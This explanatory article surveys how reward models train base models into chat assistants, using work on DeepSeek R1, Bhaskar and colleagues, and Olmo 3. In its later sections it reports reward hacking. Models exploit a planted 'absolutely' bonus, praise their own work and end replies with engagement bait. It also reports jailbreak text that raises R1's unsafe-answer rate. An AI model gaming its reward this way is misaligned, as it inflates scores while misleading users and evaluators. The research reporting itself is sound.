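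For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and trained a second reward model to tell them apart. The helpfulness model learned by comparing two responses, whereas the safety model scores each response separately. The rewards also cover different text:

- The helpfulness reward looks only at the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.
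- The safety reward looks at the reasoning as well, since harmful content can appear there.

Each general request belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gets only that set's reward. A refusal can therefore score well on a request in the safety set, with no penalty for being unhelpful, but the same refusal should score badly on an ordinary request. The model has to learn from the requests themselves when a refusal will score well.

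### A preference reward without examples

R1's results can't show whether the preference reward would have worked without the examples. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took about 7,500 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, had the base model write eight replies to each, and scored the replies with a reward model trained on human preferences. They then updated the base model with GRPO. The run took 120 steps and used about 60,000 replies.

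The template asked the model to plan before responding, but the reward model scored only the response. When the team also rewarded the plan, in a model first trained on examples, the model's average score across seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The team suggests that the reward model wasn't suited to judging reasoning. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward also left out the reasoning. A preference reward that scores only the response encourages clear answers but doesn't directly encourage a clear chain of thought.

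Llama's average score on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard rose from −28.4 to 15.6, and Qwen's rose from −19.8 to 29.0. The developers' own chat-tuned versions scored 10.1 for Llama and 23.1 for Qwen. Llama's result is more informative because its base model had shown no clear sign of instruction data. This suggests that a reward can teach a base model to chat even when pretraining hasn't obviously prepared it.

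Each reward-trained model's higher average over its chat-tuned version comes mostly from one benchmark. Llama scored 7.2 against −7.0 on WildBench but led by less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks. Qwen got nearly all its lead from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 54.0 against 37.1, and tied with its chat-tuned version on WildBench at 22.2. The chat-tuned Llama scored higher on a general-knowledge exam, with 70.0 against 56.2 for the reward-trained version.

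Planning before replying helped but wasn't essential. When trained with the same reward but without planning, Llama reached 9.8 and Qwen 23.5, about the same as the chat-tuned versions.

### Examples and reward on the same base models

In a second set of runs, Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models on about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This lets readers compare examples alone, reward alone and the two together. The table also includes IFBench, which tests exact and often odd instructions, such as putting three numbers in the 22nd sentence.

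| Training | Llama, chat average | Qwen, chat average | Llama, IFBench | Qwen, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.4 | −19.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| Examples only | 11.5 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 21.1 |
| Preference reward only | 15.6 | 29.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Examples, then preference reward | 35.4 | 34.7 | 15.6 | 21.8 |
| Developer's chat-tuned version | 10.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 28.2 |

For Llama, the examples alone gave about 63% of the chat improvement from both remedies combined, and the reward alone gave about 69%. For Qwen, the figures were about 71% and 90%. Since these shares add up to well over 100%, the model must learn largely the same things from both. A base model needs one of the two to become good at chat, but it doesn't have to be the example conversations.

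Creative writing is an exception. Llama scored 75.1 on the story-writing test after learning from examples and 49.0 after training by reward. Qwen scored 69.5 and 54.0. A model that learns from examples can imitate good stories from the start, while training by reward can only reinforce the best of the eight stories the model writes for each prompt, even if all eight are dull.

Examples also made the training more reliable. GRPO worked from both base models, but other methods often failed. With PPO, the Qwen base model's chat average barely moved, ending at −19.4. When the model was first fine-tuned on the examples, it reached 29.4 with PPO. With direct preference optimization, the Llama base model ended at −21.1, compared with 21.7 when it was fine-tuned on the examples first.

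That second failure probably came from the training data. In these runs, direct preference optimization learned from pairs of replies that the model had written before training began. An untrained Llama writes few good replies, so most pairs would have contrasted a bad reply with a worse one. With GRPO, the model writes new replies throughout training, so it can build on its own improvements.

### Human guidance inside the reward

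Bhaskar and colleagues gave their base models no example responses to imitate. The models still got some information about what a good response looks like from the scores of a reward model, which had learned from many comparisons between responses. R1-Zero's reward provided no such information.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama run that began with examples, using two other reward models. The chat average reached 14.8 with a weaker one and 39.0 with a stronger one, compared with 11.5 from the examples alone. The requests and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward models' judgments.

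Examples can also enter training through the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues tested models from another project, BLEUBERI, which scores a reply by how much its wording overlaps with a reference response. The reference responses therefore influence every update, although the model never trains directly on their text. The version built on the Llama base model averaged about 0.4 on the three chat benchmarks, far above the untrained model but well below the 15.6 reached with the preference reward.

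Chat training by reward alone is therefore still instruction in assistant norms, given through judgments instead of demonstrations. DeepSeek's preference reward also drew on earlier instruction, because it came from V3, which had learned what people like during its own chat training.

### Exact instructions need their own check

The preference reward barely improved how well the models followed exact instructions. On IFBench, Llama gained 1.0 point and Qwen 0.7, and both stayed well below their chat-tuned versions. Bhaskar and colleagues think a preference model is poor at detecting whether a reply obeys a rule such as "do not use commas".

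A reward that doesn't account for such rules can teach a model to break them. Suppose four of eight replies avoid commas as the user asked, but the other four are fuller and more pleasant to read. If the reward model gives the replies without commas 10 on average and the others 12, the group mean is 11. The replies without commas then have an average advantage of −1 and the others +1, before any division by the standard deviation, so training makes commas more likely. Basing the reward on a program that checks for commas would reverse the signs.

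Something similar happened in the runs that began with examples. After training with the preference reward, both models followed checkable instructions less often, although judges scored their chat replies much higher. Llama's IFEval score fell from 56.0 to 36.4, and Qwen's fell from 56.4 to 46.8.

R1 didn't have this problem. Its IFEval score rose from 78.1 to 83.3 in the stage that included the preference reward. DeepSeek credits instruction-following data in the last rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1's reward model was also far larger than the 8-billion-parameter one Bhaskar and colleagues used, and may have been capable enough to detect violations of small formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas. Its judge also had explicit instructions to consider whether a response followed the prompt.

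Ettinger and colleagues rewarded instruction following more directly, using a program to check whether replies followed exact instructions. In the instruction-following run of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, each request came with up to five constraints, and a reply earned 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. For general chat, Qwen3 32B scored each reply between 0 and 1, with a reference answer for comparison on some requests.

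The instruction-following reward rose during training, so a base model can learn to follow exact instructions without supervised fine-tuning. In the run that mixed mathematics, code, instructions and chat, every reward improved, but each improved less than when the model trained on that task alone. A model can improve on its training tasks, which these rewards measure, without improving as much on new requests. The Olmo base model had also seen plenty of instruction data in mid-training, which makes the result less relevant to R1-Zero.

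Olmo 3 Think, the version that was fine-tuned, shows the reward's effect more clearly on a separate test, IFEval. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised its score from 77.9 to 82.8. Preference tuning without those rewards lowered it to 75.9.

The program also fails to detect some flaws, since a reply can contain the right number of paragraphs and still be poor. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think model on IFEval-style constraints alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. Adding requests scored by the AI judge preserved both abilities, which suggests that a model needs a separate reward for each of these two norms.

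### How models exploit a reward model

DeepSeek limited training with the preference reward to 400 steps because longer training risked reward hacking. In one of its runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rewards computed by a program. It considers training for that long on tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, an open problem.

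Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately added a flaw to the reward to measure how quickly a model would find it. Any response containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of half a standard deviation. They trained two Llama models that had already learned from examples, only one of which planned its replies.

| Training step | Replies with "absolutely", no plan | Replies with "absolutely", with a plan |
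|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The planning model used the word in only 1% of its replies at the start, but the word dominated its replies within 70 steps. The flaw was artificial and unusually easy to exploit, but real reward models have biases that can spread in the same way.

In the runs without the bonus, replies grew by about 170 words. Out of every 100 replies, the planning model praised its own work in 22 more than before and ended 23 more with an offer designed to keep the user talking. The other model used about seven more bullets per reply on average.

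These habits make the chat scores harder to interpret, since AI judges may score highly some of the same things as the reward model. A small blind test with people is somewhat reassuring. On 50 WildBench requests, they preferred the planning model 60% of the time over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model almost nine times its size. But the planning model in this test had learned from both examples and reward, so the result provides little evidence about the version that learned from reward alone.

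A preference reward therefore teaches the model to respond in whatever way a particular judge scores highest, and the longer the training runs, the more of the judge's mistakes the model learns.

### Teaching harmlessness by reward

None of these three projects tested whether a safety reward can teach a base model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek introduced its safety reward only after fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues chose everyday requests over a broader set that included many attempts to get around safety training, and their benchmarks don't measure refusal. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on about 110,000 safety examples and used more in preference tuning, but their reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, code, instruction following and chat.

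Even with a safety reward on top of examples, R1 still gave many unsafe answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, with GPT-4o as the judge, R1 answered 25.2% of 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English unsafely, compared with 17.6% for V3. When DeepSeek added text designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and V3's to 36.4%. There are no matching results for Dev3, so the safety reward may still have helped a great deal.

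R1's reasoning seems to be less safe than its answers. On HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, R1 scored 58.0 on its answers alone and 35.0 when the judge also evaluated its chain of thought. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both, but was active for at most 400 steps.

DeepSeek's service relies partly on a filter outside the model. If a user's message contains a listed keyword, V3 reviews the conversation and can have the reply withdrawn. On the test questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. When the questions came with the added text meant to defeat the safeguards, the filter cut unsafe answers to 4.3%. People who download R1 and run it themselves don't get this filter.

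A safety reward might work from a base model. Du and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight replies would contain at least one refusal (1 − 0.79⁸), so the reward would usually have a refusal to reinforce. Training would also need to include ordinary requests, or the model might learn to refuse everything. The reward might also reinforce incompetent refusals, unless the reward model could distinguish them from competent ones.

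A specific identity would be much harder to teach with a reward. DeepSeek could show R1 its name in an example, but a reward could reinforce the name only after R1 had produced it by chance.
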